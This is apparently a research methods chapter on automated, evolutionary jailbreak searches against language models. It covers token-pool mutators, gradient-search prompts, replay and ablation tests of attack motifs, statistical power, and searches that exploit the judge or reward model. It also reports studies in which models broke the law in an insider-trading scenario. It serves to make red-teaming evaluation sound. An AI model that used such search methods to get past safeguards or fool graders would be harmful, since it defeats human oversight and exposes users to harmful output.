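Some searches replace the language-model mutator with a program that assembles prompts from a stock of fragments. The stock then influences which prompts the search tries, as the mutator's habits otherwise would. *Compositional Evolutionary Probing of LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a search of this kind against the small open model Llama 3 8B Instruct. The program combined phrases, separators, instructions and blocks of tokens (the words and pieces of words that a language model reads). When a block scored well repeatedly, the program added it to the stock as a new phrase.

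Six experiments differed only in their token pool. The program promoted 40 blocks with a curated pool of 5,000 tokens, mostly pieces of programming code and web markup, and none with a random pool of the same size. The study concludes that a pool's composition matters more than its size, and interprets the promoted fragments as a sign that Llama 3's safety training interacts with the code-related parts of its pretraining data.

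The curated pool produced 40 promotions and the random pool produced none, which is evidence that the curated pool contained something useful. If any string of tokens could earn promotion, the random pool should have produced some too. The difference is weaker evidence of how many separate weaknesses there are, because each promoted block becomes material for later prompts and can help produce further promotions.

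We can't tell whether code was the active ingredient without knowing how much of the curated pool was code. Suppose, for illustration, that 36 of the 40 promoted blocks were code. If code made up 90% of the pool, we would expect 36 from promoting blocks at random, so the result would come from the choices of the people who assembled the pool. If code made up 30%, we would expect only 12, and the threefold enrichment would mean that selection favoured code.

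The empty result from the random pool doesn't settle this either. Suppose a successful block needs three code tokens and code makes up 10% of the random pool. Only 0.1% of three-token blocks would qualify, compared with 73% if the pool were 90% code. A search using the random pool could therefore miss a real weakness to code. But the curated pool may have differed from the random one in other ways, such as how rare its tokens were or how often they included punctuation.

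The experiments don't establish the link to pretraining. They all used the same target, so the target's pretraining never varied. Code might succeed because Llama 3's safety training contained few requests mixed with code, because markup makes the target treat a request as text to process, or because the judge gives higher scores to answers that contain code. If the pretraining explanation is right, the same pool should work less well on models that had seen less code. Investigators could test this by running each pool against several targets. They could also build pools with equal numbers of code tokens and equally rare tokens of other kinds, then compare each kind's share of promotions with its share when the program promotes blocks at random.

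### Odd prompts from gradient search

Gradient search is the best-known source of strange-looking prompts. It requires access to the target's weights, which it uses to estimate how replacing each token would change the probability of a desired output. It then tries the most promising replacements and keeps the best. The results often look like gibberish, with broken words, names and bits of code.

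Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, used this method on 17 open models and a small model trained on children's stories. They searched for strings of tokens that would have the same effect on a model as an ordinary sentence, not for attacks. They removed one token at a time and measured how much the model's behaviour changed. In most prompts, one token had far more influence than any other, and many of the rest were filler with very little effect. We learn little about the target from a filler token that recurs across such prompts.

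The most influential tokens were mainly punctuation and nouns, both in the gibberish prompts from gradient search and in ordinary prompts. The two kinds differed more clearly in how common their tokens were. In ordinary text, a few words account for much of what is written, while gradient search used its vocabulary more evenly. On a scale where 1 means that every token is equally common, its prompts for the model Pythia scored 0.93, compared with 0.80 for ordinary prompts. The gradient-search prompts also relied more on tokens that were rare in the training data.

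Melamed and colleagues suggest that models have learned little about these rare tokens, which may give the optimiser a stronger signal. If so, rare tokens recur partly because of how the search works. Chance could also contribute, because most tokens in a large vocabulary are rare and picking evenly among them would produce mostly rare ones. Random strings of tokens are therefore a better baseline than ordinary English, and a neutral run of the same search would be better still.

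Code fragments thus turn up in both gradient search and the token-pool experiment. This would independently support a weakness to code only if the fragments were more common in each search than in its own baseline.

### Habits that models share

Swapping mutators works best if the models have different habits, and often they don't. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models answer 100 open-ended questions 50 times each. The average similarity in meaning between different models' answers to the same question ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, out of a maximum of 1. Models from different companies sometimes used identical phrases, as DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o did in an advertisement for phone cases. The researchers warn that a group of models may bring less variety than its size suggests.

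Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that two answers to one question are bound to be similar because they share a topic and a format. Jiang and colleagues used answers to unrelated questions as their baseline, which have a similarity of only about 0.11. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same question, and found a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Part of the effect remained under this stricter test, since pairs of answers to one question exceeded a similarity of 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs that expressed different ideas.

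Their most striking figure doesn't depend on similarity scores. They asked 15 models from three companies for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river. In the earlier study's data from 43 other models, the share was 90.2%. Time drew some of the least varied answers of the 12 topics they tried, so this is an extreme case. The river is also an old human metaphor, and the models may have learned it from people.

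Mutators could share attack themes in the same way, and a theme they all tended to produce would keep appearing whenever the mutator was replaced, even if the target had no weakness to it. Identical seeds add to the overlap, as do expert hints in the instructions. Besides running each mutator without selection, investigators can include at least one that isn't a language model, such as a program that swaps and recombines phrases at random.

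Choosing models from different companies may not be enough. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same answer when both are wrong, especially if they are accurate or share characteristics. Two models with no publicly known connection agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) also found signs of shared errors between GPT-4.1 and Claude models, but there were only 12 such errors and the result was not statistically significant. Both studies concern wrong answers, and models that share errors may not share writing habits. The hacking agents' choices also show that models can differ clearly in how they attack, so swapping models is still worthwhile, although a swap is more informative when a motif disappears than when it stays.

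### One model in several roles

The source of a recurring motif is hardest to identify when the same model is mutator, target and judge. *NAAMSE* (Pai, Shah and Patel, 2026) presents an evolutionary system for testing AI agents, and Gemini 2.5 Flash filled all three roles in its main experiments. A motif that is common in Gemini's training data might be easy for it to write, likely to affect its answers and likely to score highly. All three effects would make the motif recur, and repeating the search with the same model would not separate them. Shelar and Desell's search had a milder form of the problem, with Llama 3.1 8B as both mutator and target.

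Pai and colleagues compared their full system with versions that lacked one of its parts. The average score was 79.8 out of 100 for the full system, 54.8 with mutation alone and 42.9 without mutation. Each figure comes from a single run of ten steps, so luck could account for much of the difference. The researchers also had three other models check the prompts with the maximum score, and all three agreed that the prompts had succeeded. This is useful evidence against gross errors by the judge on the top prompts, but it doesn't show whether the prompts resembled one another because of the mutator or the target.

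Sharing a model between roles doesn't always inflate the measured failure rate. In Zhang, Lv and colleagues' table, the seven runs in which one model both wrote and judged the prompts averaged a failure rate of 23.1%, compared with 25.3% for the other 42. The one run with Kimi in all three roles had a rate of 17.5%, below Kimi's average both as a writer and as a judge. Each pairing was run only once, so these differences may be noise.

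The way to separate the roles of the mutator, target and judge with the fewest searches is to replace one at a time. At ten runs each, the original system and the three altered versions take 40 searches, whereas testing every combination of two models in three roles takes 80. Replacing only one role at a time can't detect interactions between roles. Suppose a motif recurs only when the mutator and target are the same model, perhaps because that model responds strongly to its own style of writing. The motif would disappear when either role changed, as if it depended on each separately. To detect the interaction, investigators would also have to put the new model in both roles and see whether the motif returned.

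## Testing whether the motif causes the failure

Comparing whole searches helps explain why a motif recurs. To learn whether it makes the target fail, investigators take finished prompts out of the search, change one thing at a time and send every version to the target repeatedly. There are five tests, in this order:

| Test | What investigators do | What a lasting effect rules out |
|---|---|---|
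| Replay | Send the same prompt again, many times | The prompt succeeded by luck |
| Removal | Delete the motif | The motif is only a passenger |
| Replacement | Swap it for a motif of equal length, style and rarity | Any similar text in that place would do |
| Insertion | Add it to prompts that never had it | It works only in the prompts that survived with it |
| Paraphrase | Reword everything around it | The effect depends on the exact surrounding words |

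### Replay and the luck of the winners

Replay sends the same prompt repeatedly, each time in a new conversation with a new random seed. The share of attempts that succeed estimates the prompt's success rate. The score from the search is a poor estimate because the search kept the prompt for its high score.

Suppose a search tries 1,000 prompts five times each, and every prompt has a true success rate of 10%. The chance that a given prompt succeeds at least three times is

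10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00856,

so about 8.6 prompts will do so, with an average score of 61%. If the mutator puts a lighthouse in 40% of all prompts, about 3.4 of these apparent winners contain one, although it does nothing. Replay returns them all to about 10%.

Real searches mix weak and strong prompts. If ten of the 1,000 prompts truly succeed 60% of the time, about 6.8 of them will reach three successes, along with 8.5 of the weak ones, so more than half of the winners are still weak. If each winner is then replayed twenty times and classed as strong when it succeeds at least seven times, fewer than 1% of either kind will end up in the wrong group.

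Statisticians call this optimism the winner's curse. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, model it for systems that rewrite their own instructions and keep the best-scoring version. If the best of *K* candidates wins, its score is too high on average by

κ *e*² / √(*s*² + *e*²),

where *s* is the true spread between candidates, *e* is the noise in each score, and κ depends on *K* (1.03 for 4 candidates, 1.77 for 16). With 16 candidates and both *s* and *e* at 10 percentage points, the excess is about 12.5 points. Four times as many attempts per candidate would halve *e* and cut the excess to about 4.

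In the main experiment, small Qwen models rewrote instructions for classification and math tasks. When the loop used the same 16 test items throughout to choose between versions, its final score was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on 600 unused items. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. GEPA, an evolutionary prompt optimiser, had the same problem. With 16 validation items, its measured improvement on sorting bank customers' questions was 18.8 points, but the real improvement was 1.2. These scores were noisy because the test sets were small. In an attack search that scores each prompt on one answer, the noise comes from the target's sampling instead.

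Hu and Tang also tried stricter rules for accepting a rewrite, but none reliably improved complete runs. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused items after the run removed the average bias and reduced the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. An attack search can likewise tolerate noisy selection if investigators save some of their budget for replay.

The replay must not become another round of selection. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, recommend freezing the shortlist before collecting fresh data, then using separate parts of that data to choose a candidate and to score it. If investigators replay 100 prompts and report the ten best, they need to replay those ten again.

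Prompts that succeed once often fail when replayed. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) studied an attack that tries many random variations of a request until one works. The researchers resent each successful prompt 100 times. At temperature 1, where the target's answers vary most, the prompts succeeded on average 30% of the time for text, 25% for images and 15% for audio. At temperature 0, where the target nearly always gives its most probable answer, most prompts either kept working or kept failing. The replay temperature should therefore match the one users will encounter. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) warns that tests without random sampling can make a model look safer than it is in use.

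### Giving every attack its own success rate

Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, replayed every attack, including those that had failed. They sent each of 384 different attacks written by GPT-4o to a randomly seeded target 50 times, for 19,200 attempts. GPT-4o was also the target and judge, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the three roles.

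Many of the attacks had success rates near zero, while others succeeded far more often. The overall attack success rate doesn't show this difference. An average of 10% could mean that every attack works 10% of the time, or that a tenth of the attacks always work and the rest never do.

The researchers chose 384 attacks so that the overall rate would be accurate to within 5 percentage points. Individual rates are less precise, since with 50 attempts a rate near 50% is accurate only to within about 14 points.

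Freenor and colleagues then looked for pairs of similar attacks with very different success rates and had GPT-4o use the contrasts to improve the attack generator's instructions. This worked better than using pairs in which one attack succeeded and the other failed on a single attempt each, probably because single attempts are noisy. Two attacks that each work half the time will differ on a single attempt in 50% of cases, which means that many of those pairs contain no real contrast. After 50 attempts each, their measured success rates would differ by at least 30 percentage points in less than 1% of cases.

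Such pairs are a good place to look for motifs, but they don't identify the cause, because two similar attacks usually differ in several ways.

Any comparison also needs the same number of attempts on both sides. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) notes that a 1% chance per attempt becomes about 60% over 90 attempts. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues also sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, 100 times each. By the stricter of two judges, half of the requests succeeded at least once, although none had in their main benchmark. If a search tries a motif 100 times, the motif could therefore be credited with successes that the plain request would have produced anyway.

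Replay needs new answers from the target, since asking the judge again about an old answer measures the judge's randomness. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, found that success rates fell by 12 to 24 points when they required ten harmful verdicts out of ten instead of a single one. The drop disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to 0, so the judge's randomness had caused it. Comparing average success rates is also a better way to measure a motif's effect than an all-or-nothing rule, because a prompt that succeeds 90% of the time would pass ten attempts in a row only 35% of the time.

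### Removing and replacing the motif

A prompt may keep succeeding on replay for reasons unrelated to its motif. The simplest test is to delete the motif and replay both versions equally often. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that ran edits of this kind to explain odd behaviour in other models. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a short function's results in 26 of 30 answers. After the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30.

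Many plausible explanations failed the same kind of test. The researchers counted an edit as having no effect if it changed the rate by 15 points or less. Their collection includes many such edits that the agent had considered promising enough to try. But with 30 answers per version, chance can easily produce a difference of 20 points, so smaller real effects would be hard to detect.

Deleting the motif can mislead because it often changes other things too:

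- **Length.** The prompt gets shorter, and some targets refuse short prompts more often than long ones.
- **Fluency.** A deleted phrase can leave a broken sentence, and the target may react to the bad grammar. Repairing the sentence changes more words.
- **The request.** Without its fictional framing, a request for a scene may become a direct request for instructions. The two versions no longer ask for the same thing, so a difference in success could come from either change.

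Replacement deals with the first two problems. Suppose a prompt set in a lighthouse succeeds 40% of the time, and deleting the setting reduces this to 15%. The lighthouse seems to add 25 points. But if a version set in a windmill succeeds 35% of the time, the lighthouse adds only about 5 points over the windmill, and the other 20 come from having a setting of that kind. The motif worth investigating is then "a described setting", which investigators would miss if they counted only lighthouses.

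The replacement should match the original in length, grammar, tone and rarity. Rarity matters because unusual words can have their own effects, and gradient search relies heavily on them. One replacement isn't enough, since it might also help or hurt. In the Gemma example, the agent tried several pairs of parameter names. "Upper" and "lower" still caused the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it. This suggests that names implying a range caused the error, not just "max" and "min".

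Someone who doesn't know the results can check that the request stayed the same by reading both versions and saying what each one asks for. If a framing can't be removed without changing the request, investigators can only compare it with other framings. In a summary of the same study, Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that it is often difficult to design an edit that isolates one cause.

A search-and-replace command that finds no match leaves the prompt unchanged, which makes the motif appear to have no effect. A program should confirm that every edited prompt differs from its original in the intended way.

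### Inserting the motif elsewhere

Removal and replacement tests use only prompts that survived the search. In those prompts, the motif and the surrounding text were inherited together, so they may fit each other unusually well. An insertion test starts with new prompts that never contained the motif. Investigators add the motif to a randomly chosen half of them and a matched replacement to the other half. Because the assignment is random, any large difference between the halves comes from the motif.

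The new prompts should sometimes succeed without the motif. If they almost always fail, a modest boost may not show up, and if they almost always succeed, there is little room for the motif to raise the success rate. A program can insert a name or setting at a fixed place, but a structural motif, such as a request broken into numbered steps, usually requires a language model to rewrite the prompt. The same model should then rewrite the control prompts too, or its habits will appear in only one group.

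Paraphrasing keeps the motif and changes the wording around it. If the effect survives 50 varied rewordings, the target probably responds to the motif itself. If it survives only two, the effect may also depend on a particular neighbouring phrase or on the original prompt as a whole.

Rewording a prompt can greatly change a model's behavior even when the meaning stays the same. In *Minor Wording Changes, Major Shifts in AI Behavior*, Henselmans and Prinzhorn (2025) tested models on a scenario that tempts an AI system to trade on inside information, using 36 versions with the same central dilemma. With superficial changes to the text, three models went from never breaking the law to breaking it in 70% to 88% of runs. If irrelevant rewordings can move the rate this far, a difference between one prompt with a motif and one without it is weak evidence that the motif causes the failure. The comparison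 has to average over many prompts. Measuring the effect of some irrelevant edits shows how large a difference to expect without any motif.

### A weakness confined to certain wordings

A follow-up by Henselmans and Libert (2026), *Published Safety Prompts May Create Evaluation Blind Spots*, shows that a weakness can be real and still narrow. They compared the published version of the insider-trading scenario with 200 rewordings, 50 each that were much shorter, slightly shorter, slightly longer and much longer. Each model received every version 100 times.

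Aithos' *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data* reports that Llama 3.3 broke the law in more than 85% of runs with the published wording, but almost never with much shorter versions. Qwen 3 broke it in about 31% of runs with the published wording, and rarely with much shorter or much longer versions. Claude Sonnet 4 always refused.

With 100 runs, a rate of 85% is accurate to within about 7 points, so luck can't explain Llama's failures. If investigators had paraphrased the prompt only by shortening it, they might have dismissed a weakness that any user of the original text could trigger. A test of the original text alone would have suggested that both models fail at insider trading in general.

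The weakness is less clearly defined than the report's title suggests. Qwen 3 failed at similar rates on rewordings of about the same length, so the exact words can't be the whole cause. Llama 3.3 also failed often on longer versions, although the rate varied a lot between them. Length itself may matter, or the much shorter versions may have left out details that put pressure on the model.

Aithos suggests that the published prompt may have entered the newer models' training data and made them more sensitive to it. This remains unproven, because several older models also failed most often near the published wording, including Claude Haiku 3, which should not have been trained on it. For those models, Aithos suggests that the prompt happens to combine length, structure and framing in a way that brings out the behaviour. Selection could have contributed, because if the scenario's creators refined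 it until it worked on GPT-4, most rewordings would probably work less well.

### When several parts work together

Removal and insertion can give opposite answers when two parts of a prompt interact. Suppose a prompt succeeds 60% of the time with both a fictional framing and a claim to be a nurse, and 10% of the time with neither. In the first case below, either part is enough on its own, while in the second, the prompt needs both.

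| | Either part is enough | Both parts are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Success with only one part | 60% | 10% |
| Loss from removing one part | 0 points | 50 points |
| Gain from inserting one part into a plain prompt | 50 points | 0 points |
| Shapley value of each part | 25 points | 25 points |

Leave-one-out attribution removes each part in turn and records the loss. In the first case, removing either part alone causes no loss, so neither appears to matter, although removing both would cause a loss of 50 points. In the second, removing either part causes a loss of 50 points, so the two attributions total 100, twice the actual difference.

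The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, divides the difference exactly. Let *v*(*S*) be the success rate of a prompt that keeps only the parts in the set *S*. The value of part *i* in a prompt with *n* parts is

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)],

where the sum covers every set *S* that leaves out *i*. This is the average gain from adding the part when all the parts arrive in random order. Both parts get 25 points in both cases, so Shapley values alone can't tell investigators whether the parts duplicate or depend on each other. For two suspected parts, it is simpler to test all four combinations and report all four rates.

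A third method removes parts at random and fits a sparse linear model to the results:

predicted success = *b*₀ + *b*₁*z*₁ + … + *b*ₙ*z*ₙ.

Here *z*ᵢ is 1 if part *i* remains and 0 if it doesn't. The fitting procedure adds a penalty, λ Σ|*b*ᵢ|, which pushes the smaller coefficients to zero. Investigators can add products such as *z*₁*z*₂ to find interactions. In the example, the coefficient of that product would be −50 points if either part alone is enough and +50 if both are necessary.

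The costs differ greatly for a prompt with ten parts:

| Method | Queries to the target | Approximate margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, 50 attempts per version | 550 | 20 points |
| Exact Shapley values, 50 attempts per version | 51,200 | A few points |
| Shapley values from 1,000 random orders | 11,000 | 4 points |
| Linear model, 1,000 random removals | 1,000 | 6 points |

The linear model needs few queries because each one provides information about all ten parts. The margin in the table applies when each part has a 50% chance of being kept, which is often a bad choice for attack prompts. If an attack needs three particular parts, only one version in eight would keep them all, and most of the others would fail whatever else they contained. Keeping each part 90% of the time leaves all three in place in 73% of versions, but the program then needs more queries to measure each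 part equally well. A part with a coefficient of zero may still have a small effect, because the penalty also removes small real effects.

All three methods have the same problems as deletion, and worse ones when they remove several parts at once and leave only fragments. The result also depends on the unit removed. Melamed and colleagues removed single tokens from optimised prompts and found that one token usually dominated, but this method would miss a pair of tokens that could each substitute for the other. Attribution is therefore most useful for choosing which motifs to test by replacement and insertion.

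Regression can also be the main analysis if investigators design the variations in advance. *Propensity Inference*, by Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, measured how 12 features of a model's situation affected its tendency to take unsanctioned actions. They used Bayesian generalised linear models to estimate the size and uncertainty of each effect. They also took steps to avoid circular analysis, the mistake of testing a hypothesis on the same data used to choose it.

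At present, editing the prompt and replaying it is a more dependable way to find the cause of a failure than looking inside the target. Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools that interpret a model's internal activity. An AI agent had to predict whether a proposed edit would change the model's behaviour, and it did no better with any of the tools than with the transcript alone. The tools' outputs usually included both the feature and the behaviour, but rarely a claim that one caused the other. They didn't test tools that intervene in the model's internal activity.

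### How many runs and replays to collect

Even 150 attempts leave a lot of uncertainty. As Beyer and colleagues calculate, 75 successes out of 150 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 42% to 58%. Comparing two rates takes more data. If attempts were independent, the number needed for each version would be

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² *v* / Δ², with *v* = *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂).

Δ is the difference between the success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂. The usual choices are *z*₁ = 1.96, for a 5% risk of a false alarm, and *z*₂ = 0.84, for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If a motif raises success from 20% to 30%, *v* is 0.37 and each version needs about 291 attempts.

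Attempts from one search run aren't independent, because its prompts share ancestors. A motif may add 25 points in one run, where the surrounding text suits it, and nothing in another. If τ is the typical spread of the motif's effect between runs, and each run provides *m* attempts with each version, the number of runs needed is

*R* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² (τ² + *v*/*m*) / Δ².

The number of motifs matters as well. If investigators test 20 useless motifs at the 5% level, they have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 5% by 20 and raises *z*₁ to 3.02. For the same 10-point effect, with τ at 15 points, the requirements are:

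| Attempts per version in each run | Runs to test one motif | Runs to test 20 motifs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 76 | 145 |
| 20 | 33 | 62 |
| 200 | 20 | 37 |
| Unlimited | 18 | 34 |

Testing one motif takes at least 18 runs, regardless of the amount of replay, because replay doesn't show how the effect varies between searches. Ten runs with 29 attempts per version would nearly reach the 291 attempts from the simple formula, but would have only about a 40% chance of detecting the effect.

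More replay is still worthwhile, because it reduces the number of searches needed and each search takes many queries. If each search scores 2,000 prompts, 33 runs with 20 attempts per version take about 67,000 queries to the target, while 20 runs with 200 attempts per version take 48,000. Investigators rarely know τ in advance, but they can estimate it from a few pilot runs if they leave those runs out of the final test.

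Testing fewer motifs also saves runs. Investigators can use enrichment or attribution to choose three candidates instead of 20, as long as the final test uses new runs. The Holm correction, which Hu and Tang used, tests the strongest result against the strictest threshold and relaxes the threshold for the others. It controls false alarms just as well as the Bonferroni correction does, and it never detects fewer real effects.

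An insertion test can take far fewer queries, because its prompts don't have to come from a search. The harmful requests then replace runs in the formula. If the motif's effect varies as much between requests as it did between runs, the test would need 33 requests with 20 attempts per version, or 1,320 queries.

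## Checking whether the search exploited the judge and not the target

In the tests described so far, a judge decides whether the target failed, so a motif can spread by changing the judge's verdict even if the target's answers are harmless. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that an automated attacker can count as successful by finding weaknesses in the grader.

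During development, Rainbow Teaming first scored answers with a reward model, a model trained to rate text. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Mikayel Samvelyan recalls that the search produced prompts so unusual that the reward model failed on them as well as the target. The reward model began to rate safe answers as unsafe, and the search favoured the prompts that caused this. The team switched to a judge that compares two answers, which was harder to exploit.

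Neutral runs and sham feedback don't show whether a motif exploits the judge or the target, because in both cases it spreads only under real scores. Replay, removal and insertion will also seem to confirm a weakness in the target if the same judge scores the answers.

### How harmless answers come to count as failures

A judge can make this mistake for several reasons. A rule that looks for alarming words may flag a refusal that repeats the request. A judge may also flag a story that sounds sinister but contains nothing useful. If it reads only the start of a long answer, it may miss a refusal further on. Beyer and colleagues recommend judging the whole answer, partly because answer length varies so much between studies. Garbled text also causes errors, and Chouldechova and colleagues describe a classifier that flagged answers containing only an end-of-text marker.

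When real successes are rare, even a low error rate can make most of the reported successes false. Suppose a search scores 2,000 prompts, and ten of them draw harmful answers. If the judge catches nine of those and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless answers, it reports about 49 successes, of which 40 are false. Suppose also that a tenth of the prompts share a motif that raises the judge's false-positive rate to 10% but doesn't make the target more likely to give a harmful answer. The motif will appear in about a third of the reported successes, and the search will use those prompts as parents.

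*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measured how common false successes are. Its researchers ran several attacks on four open models, used the StrongREJECT classifier to pick out apparent successes, and had people label 6,642 of them. Only 1,437 (22%) were harmful, by the study's counts. (The text swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless, but it also notes that labels became rarer as harmfulness increased, which fits the counts.) On one target, Best-of-N looked strongest before the researchers corrected for false positives and weakest afterwards. Best-of-N can make up to 10,000 attempts per request, which gives the judge many chances to make a mistake.

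The study also reports that four other judges did little better than chance. This probably understates their general accuracy, because the test contained only answers that StrongREJECT had already flagged, which excluded most of the obvious refusals that are easy to judge. But the output of a prompt search has been filtered in the same way, so judges may be similarly unreliable on the search's winners.

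### The same answers under different judges

Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, measured how much a reported success rate depends on the judge. They used Garak, an open-source program that sends batches of attacks to a model and reports a success rate for each category. They ran 25 categories against three targets and collected about 23,000 answers. They scored every answer twice, once with Garak's own evaluators, which mostly look for fixed words and patterns, and once with the language model Grok 4.1.

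The two sets of scores were for identical answers, so the targets can't explain the differences between them. The scores differed on more than 5% of answers in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six, including one where they differed on 97%.

For the 22 unstable categories, the researchers used GPT-5.2 as a verifier. Garak's evaluators agreed with it 72% of the time, and Grok agreed with it 89% of the time. These figures measure agreement with another language model, although the paper calls them accuracy. One of the researchers labelled 200 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% of them, so it is a reasonable but imperfect substitute for a person. Seven of GPT-5.2's ten false positives came from two categories, where it tended to count partial success as full success. Garak's simple rules did better than Grok in four categories.

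Erez and colleagues also report that scores can vary by up to 33 percentage points in either direction depending on the evaluator. That figure is a worst case, because it is the share of answers on which Grok and GPT-5.2 disagreed, and the two success rates differ by that much only if every disagreement goes the same way. If the models disagree on 33 answers out of 100, with 17 in one direction and 16 in the other, the rates differ by one point.

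Beyer and colleagues compared two popular judges, StrongREJECT and the HarmBench classifier, on 5.27 million answers from ten attacks and 25 models. StrongREJECT gave lower success rates, as expected from its stricter definition of success. More worryingly, the gap varied widely, reaching 25 percentage points for some attacks and 24 for some models. An uneven gap means that the choice of judge can reverse rankings, which a uniform gap would leave intact.

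They also found a case in which human labels removed an apparent difference between two models. An automated judge scored OpenAI's o1 as resisting 87.5% of attacks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 78.9%, a significant difference (p = 0.004). With human labels, the rates were 92% and 90%, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.38). The automated figures are approximate because Beyer and colleagues read them off a published chart.

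### How the pass mark governs selection

Many judges give a score, and the search counts an attempt as a success if the score reaches a pass mark. If nearly every prompt passes, the search becomes a neutral run and the mutator's defaults accumulate.

Suppose that scores follow a bell curve and that a motif raises the average by half a standard deviation. The motif begins in 5% of prompts, and each prompt that passes leaves the same number of offspring. Without reversion to the mutator's defaults, the pass mark has a large effect:

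| Pass mark | Ordinary prompts that pass | Prompts with the motif that pass | Motif's share after 10 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 97.7% | 99.4% | 6% |
| Medium | 50% | 69% | 57% |
| High | 2.3% | 6.7% | Over 99% |

The motif has the same effect on scores in every row, so a motif that fails to spread under a low pass mark may still be a real weakness. Under a very high pass mark, only about one prompt in a population of 50 would pass at first, so hitchhiking would largely determine which motifs spread. The figure in the last row therefore holds only for very large populations.

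In *X-Teaming Evolutionary M2S*, Kim, Ha and colleagues (2025) evolved templates that pack a conversation of several turns into a single prompt, with GPT-4.1 as mutator, target and judge. In a preliminary run with a pass mark of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, 17 of 26 valid attempts succeeded (65.4%). They decided that a mark this low left too little room for improvement and raised it to 0.70. In the main run, 44.8% of 230 attempts succeeded, and the search continued for five generations.

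The higher mark made selection possible, but there is no sign that selection improved the templates. Success rates in the five generations were about 50%, 45%, 43%, 47% and 38%. Over the whole run, the three hand-written templates succeeded 46% of the time and the two evolved ones 42.5%. The researchers also tried the templates on other models, and none of the 500 attempts against GPT-5 or the 500 against Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the pass mark. A search against either model would have had nothing to select at 0.70, so the right mark depends on the target.

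Longer answers also received higher scores in the main run (correlation 0.34). Kim and colleagues suggest that the judge favours elaborate answers, but refusals are usually short, so even a perfect judge might produce such a correlation. Comparing only answers that people rate as equally harmful would show whether length itself raises the score.

Ranking prompts by score avoids a fixed pass mark but fails once many prompts reach the maximum. Samvelyan and colleagues tested a version of Rainbow Teaming that selected prompts by their score from Llama Guard, a safety classifier. Scores soon reached the cap of 1.0, after which the program rarely replaced a prompt. This version also had a lower success rate when GPT-4 judged the results, which suggests it had overfitted to Llama Guard. With a judge that compared answers in pairs, the search kept finding improvements.

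To check whether the pass mark is poorly chosen, investigators can report the share of prompts that pass in each generation. They can also rescore saved answers at several pass marks without running the target again.

### Correcting a success rate for the judge's errors

Let θ be the true success rate, *t* the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and *f* the share of harmless answers that it flags. The observed rate is

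*p* = *t*θ + *f*(1 − θ),

and solving for θ gives

θ = (*p* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*).

The judge's overall accuracy isn't enough for this calculation. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the observed rates are 60% and 46%. The observed rate would be 60% if the judge flagged 90% of harmful answers and 30% of harmless ones, and 46% if it flagged 76% and 16%. A judge can even be useless despite high accuracy. If 95% of answers are harmless, a judge that never flags anything is 95% accurate. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) makes the same point about judges that check correctness.

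A motif can create a difference in the same way. In this example, it has no effect on the target but makes the judge flag more harmless answers:

| | Prompts with the motif | Matched prompts without it |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 20% | 20% |
| Harmful answers flagged | 90% | 90% |
| Harmless answers flagged | 30% | 5% |
| Observed success rate | 42% | 22% |
| Corrected with separate error rates | 20% | 20% |
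| Corrected with the average false-positive rate, 17.5% | 34% | 6% |

The motif appears to add 20 points. Correcting each group with its own error rates removes the difference, but correcting both with the average false-positive rate widens it to 28 points, so a correction that ignores the motif can be worse than no correction.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval for the corrected rate. It's based on the variance

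[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² *f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ + θ² *t*(1 − *t*)/*m*₁] / (*t* − *f*)²,

where *n* is the number of answers the judge scored, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful answers that people labelled to measure its errors. Their method assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates in the labelled sample as in the full set. A motif that affects the judge breaks this assumption unless the labelled answers also contain the motif.

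For the motif group above, with 1,000 judged answers and 100 human labels of each kind, the corrected rate is accurate only to within about 13 points. Judging a million more answers would improve this only to about 12 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the human labels.

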